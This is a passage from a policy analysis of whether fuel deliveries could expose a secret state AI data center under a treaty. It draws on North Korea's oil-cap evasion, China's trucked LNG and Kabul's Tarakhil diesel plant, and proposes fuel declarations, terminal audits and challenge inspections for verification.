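|---|---|---|
| First known loading at Vostochny, March 2024 | Satellite images | 19 days |
| 43 tanker visits, March to November 2024 | Satellite images | Up to 8 months |
| 87 tanker deliveries, January to September 2023 | Reports by 55 countries to the UN | About 6 to 14 months |
| Rail shipments, 2024 | Leaked customs records | About 11 to 22 months |

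The 2023 deliveries come from NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024). China and Russia disputed them.

The 19 days are a poor guide to how fast anyone would find a truck-fed data center. The Open Source Centre had followed these tankers for years, and ships already on a UN blacklist made more than half of the 43 trips. Each visit also moved at least 23,000 barrels of fuel on average, or more than 120 truckloads. The rail shipments are a closer comparison because they moved overland between two cooperating governments.

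Measuring the imports also did not reveal where North Korea burned the fuel. The published evidence identifies ships, ports and companies. A hidden 50 MW site would account for about a fifth of the refined oil that South Korea estimates the country imported in 2025, but that estimate is a lower bound, and the army could plausibly have used the fuel instead. A 500 MW diesel site would need fuel equal to more than 80 percent of the country's normal oil consumption, so shortages elsewhere would be easy to notice.

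### Trucked gas in China

In China, a 500 MW site could run on trucked LNG without noticeably changing the total amount trucked nationwide. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated that trucks carried 19 million tonnes of LNG in 2017, about 12 percent of the gas China used. Some loads traveled more than 2,000 km from terminals in the south to customers in the north.

The volume has grown since then. Liang, in *The present and future of LNG in China's road transport sector*, reports that LNG-fueled heavy trucks create demand for more than 18 million tonnes a year and that transport accounts for 49 percent of China's LNG consumption. These figures imply total consumption of at least 37 million tonnes. IEEFA, an energy finance institute, puts road transport at 22 million tonnes in *Insights from China's current LNG trucking boom* (2025), which would raise the total to about 45 million.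 Liang's percentages presumably exclude gas that terminals feed into pipelines, so most of this LNG would reach its users by truck.

A 500 MW site burns 0.71 million tonnes a year, which is 1.6 to 1.9 percent of the estimated total, or 3.7 percent of the older Wood Mackenzie figure.

The same method gives an estimate of the tanker fleet. At 16 tonnes a load, delivering 37 million tonnes a year takes about 6,300 loads a day. If each trailer makes a delivery every two days, China needs roughly 12,700 trailers, and the site would use about 240 of them. Chinese trailers may carry more than 16 tonnes, which would lower both trailer counts but leave the site's share unchanged. Liang's count of 847,658 trucks covers vehicles that burn LNG, not tankers that deliver it. A 500 MW site would use as much fuel as about 33,500 of those trucks.

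The operator wouldn't need imported LNG either. Chinese plants made about 25 million tonnes of LNG in 2024, some of it from gas that coke ovens give off as a byproduct. A foreign government with perfect data on China's LNG imports could therefore miss the site's fuel entirely.

| Yearly fuel supply | Share a 50 MW site would use | Share a 500 MW site would use |
|---|---|---|
| UN cap on North Korea's refined oil: 0.5 million barrels | 146% | 1,460% |
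| North Korea's estimated refined imports in 2025: 3.5 million barrels | 21% | 209% |
| North Korea's oil consumption: 9 million barrels | 8% | 81% |
| US diesel and similar fuels: about 1,460 million barrels | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| China's LNG delivered as a liquid: 37–45 million tonnes | 0.2% | 1.6–1.9% |

National fuel totals can therefore help detect a large site in a small, isolated economy, but they are nearly useless in the United States or China, which are much more likely to have the chips. A 500 MW site in China would still receive 122 tankers a day, but a foreign analyst wouldn't have the terminal's loading records and would have to find the site from satellite images or an informant.

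### A diesel power plant in Kabul

The Tarakhil power plant near Kabul is a diesel plant of about the right size in a war zone. The American aid agency USAID built it for about $307 million. The USAID inspector general's *Review of Sustainability of Operations at Afghanistan’s Tarakhil Power Plant* (2014) describes 18 diesel engines with a combined output of 105 MW. At full load they would burn more than 600,000 liters a day. Kabul has no railway, so delivering that much fuel would take about 20 road tankers a day, each carrying 8,000 gallons.

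The inspector general estimated the yearly fuel bill at $245 million, or about $266 per MWh, which is close to the $245 per MWh calculated earlier for diesel at $3.50 a gallon. The fuel use also agrees with the earlier burn calculation, which would be 668,000 liters a day for 105 MW.

*Contract Delays Led to Cost Overruns for the Kabul Power Plant* (2010), by SIGAR, the US auditor for Afghan reconstruction, explains that USAID wanted the plant quickly because a planned supply of imported electricity was running late. Officials feared that a winter without enough power could affect the 2009 election. But the plant was late too, and its last engines became available in December 2009, the same month that imported electricity began reaching Kabul over a new line.

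The imported power cost about $0.06 per kWh, compared with $0.33 from Tarakhil, so the plant became a backup. From July 2010 to the end of 2013 it generated only 63,000 MWh, which is 2.2 percent of what its designers intended and what it could produce in 25 days at full load. Its record therefore doesn't show whether 20 tankers a day could keep reaching a site near Kabul for years.

An AI data center could afford fuel that was too expensive for Kabul's utility. The utility charged its customers about $0.09 per kWh, while a data center earns about $1.14 for each kWh it uses, at Thomas's lower revenue estimate.

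The plant had trouble with maintenance as well as fuel. A control-system fault shut down a third of it for seven months, and the local staff couldn't fix it. After an earlier failure, a contractor had to get replacement software from the manufacturer in Germany. A government with good engineers could do better, but if its secret plant used foreign engines, it might still have to ask the manufacturer for help, and the request would be a clue to the plant's existence.

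### Would a state need trucks at all?

In most cases, fuel deliveries by truck or rail probably wouldn't reveal a large data center that a government is hiding, because the government can usually power it from the national grid, a gas pipeline or a coal plant instead. The government owns or regulates the utility, so it can falsify the customer records. It can also put the data center inside a power plant, where the data center needs no fuel trucks of its own and its cooling equipment and heat look normal.

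These options are also much cheaper. Diesel for 500 MW costs about $1.1 billion a year, compared with about $110 million for pipeline gas at the American hub price. IEEFA credits China's extensive pipeline network with supplying low-cost gas throughout the country. A Chinese operator could tap a pipeline instead of paying to have the gas liquefied and trucked.

Even North Korea could run the site on its own coal without importing oil for it, so the cap would be irrelevant. The country exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). At the rate of a typical American plant, a 50 MW coal plant would burn about 220,000 tonnes a year, roughly 15 percent of those exports.

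A government could truck in fuel while it waits for a power line or pipeline, as commercial developers do. If it were racing to train a model, it might accept a year of expensive diesel to start early. But a state that can take land and skip permits also builds power lines faster than an American utility does, so it would need this stopgap for less time.

Trucks also let a state use places with little power nearby, such as an old bunker or a remote base. A new transmission line to such a place would attract the attention of the satellite analysts whom Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely on. This advantage disappears if the state is willing to build beside an existing power plant, where the cable might be only a few hundred meters long.

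A more convincing reply concerns operators with only partial protection. A provincial governor or a military service might shelter a data center that the national government has promised not to build. The secret might then have to be kept from the grid operator and the gas company, but an army unit could draw diesel from its own depot without telling either.

The treaty could also change which power source a state chooses. If inspectors monitor power plants and large grid customers but not fuel, trucked diesel becomes more attractive despite its price. Monitoring fuel would make that route riskier, even if no one ever used it. This justifies including fuel in a wider system of checks, but not making it the main check. A state planning a permanent 500 MW site would most likely hide it behind a power plant, so inspectors should look there first.

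### Fuel declarations

A treaty could require each country to declare every site that generates more than 10 MW from delivered fuel, including the site's location, purpose and monthly fuel use. Generating 10 MW from diesel takes about 400 barrels a day. Countries would also name each site's fuel suppliers, so that inspectors could compare the suppliers' figures with the site's.

The North Korea resolution is a detailed precedent. Countries that sell refined oil to North Korea must report the amount every 30 days and identify everyone involved in the deal. The UN publishes the totals by month and by source country. It warns all members when sales reach 75, 90 and 95 percent of the cap, and members must stop selling at 95 percent.

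The system failed when a supplier stopped reporting. Russia has reported no refined oil sales to North Korea since early 2024, according to the South Korean lawmaker cited in the Miami Herald. The official total for 2025 was 483,139 barrels, just under the cap, while South Korean intelligence estimated the real figure at more than 3.5 million. Lloyd's List (2025) reports that official records for 2024 showed deliveries of less than 60 percent of the cap, although the tankers at Vostochny alone had carried more than twice the cap.

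North Korea buys its fuel from other countries, so an honest supplier can expose its cheating. Cheating would be harder to catch under an AI treaty if a country refined its own diesel, because that country would report both the sale and the purchase.

### Terminal records and spot checks

Inspectors could test the declarations by comparing the fuel that leaves refineries and terminals with the fuel that declared users receive. A national comparison is too coarse. In a country that uses 4 million barrels of diesel a day, a 1 percent error is 40,000 barrels a day, enough to run 1,000 MW. At an average American terminal, a 1 percent error is about 4,200 gallons a day, enough for only 2.5 MW. Inspectors would therefore need records from individual terminals, including military depots.

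They could also choose truckloads at random and check where they went. If all 4 million barrels moved by truck, the country would have about 21,000 diesel loads a day, and a 100 MW site would receive 21 of them. Checking 1,000 random loads would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that went to the site, and checking 3,000 would give a 95 percent chance. For a 500 MW site, checking 1,000 would give a 99 percent chance. These odds assume that the site's loads appear in the records and that inspectors who visit the site recognize it despite its cover story.

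The United States already makes similar checks on weapons exports. Under its Blue Lantern program, which Wasil and colleagues describe, officials check buyers before approving a sale and can visit after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be. Under the North Korea resolution, a government that suspects a cargo is illegal can ask other countries for shipping information, and they must answer promptly. A fuel treaty could give inspectors the same right to ask about a tanker, a rail shipment or an unexplained payment.

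### Inspecting large fuel users

Records can only point inspectors to a site, so inspectors also need a right to visit it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses satellite images to check governments' declarations and plan its inspections. An AI inspectorate could do the same with fuel. If images show a row of running engines where the country has declared an empty depot, inspectors would ask to visit.

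Military sites are the hardest case because a government may have legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this with challenge inspections. A member can request one at any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors enter the country, and the host can cover sensitive equipment. At a fuel-burning site, inspectors could follow the cables from the generators and look for computers at the other end, without seeing what else the base contains. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation is embarrassing.

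Giving a country a chance to explain first would reduce that risk. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that now tracks North Korea's sanctions violations, contacted 35 governments before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), and some replied with new information. A cheating government could use the warning to move chips or burn papers, but it couldn't quickly remove dozens of engines, their fuel tanks and the cooling equipment.

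The inspectorate also has to be able to keep operating after it finds a violation. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts on North Korea three weeks after the first known loading, when the panel was already tracking ships and companies involved in the Russian shipments. The panel's mandate ended on April 30, 2024. The MSMT took over much of its work that October, but Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to give the new team less authority because the Council didn't create it. Before the veto, China and Russia had also twice stopped the UN sanctions committee from declaring that North Korea had broken the cap, according to the South China Morning Post.

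Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organization's executive council votes against it within 12 hours, so the accused country and a few allies can't vote it down.
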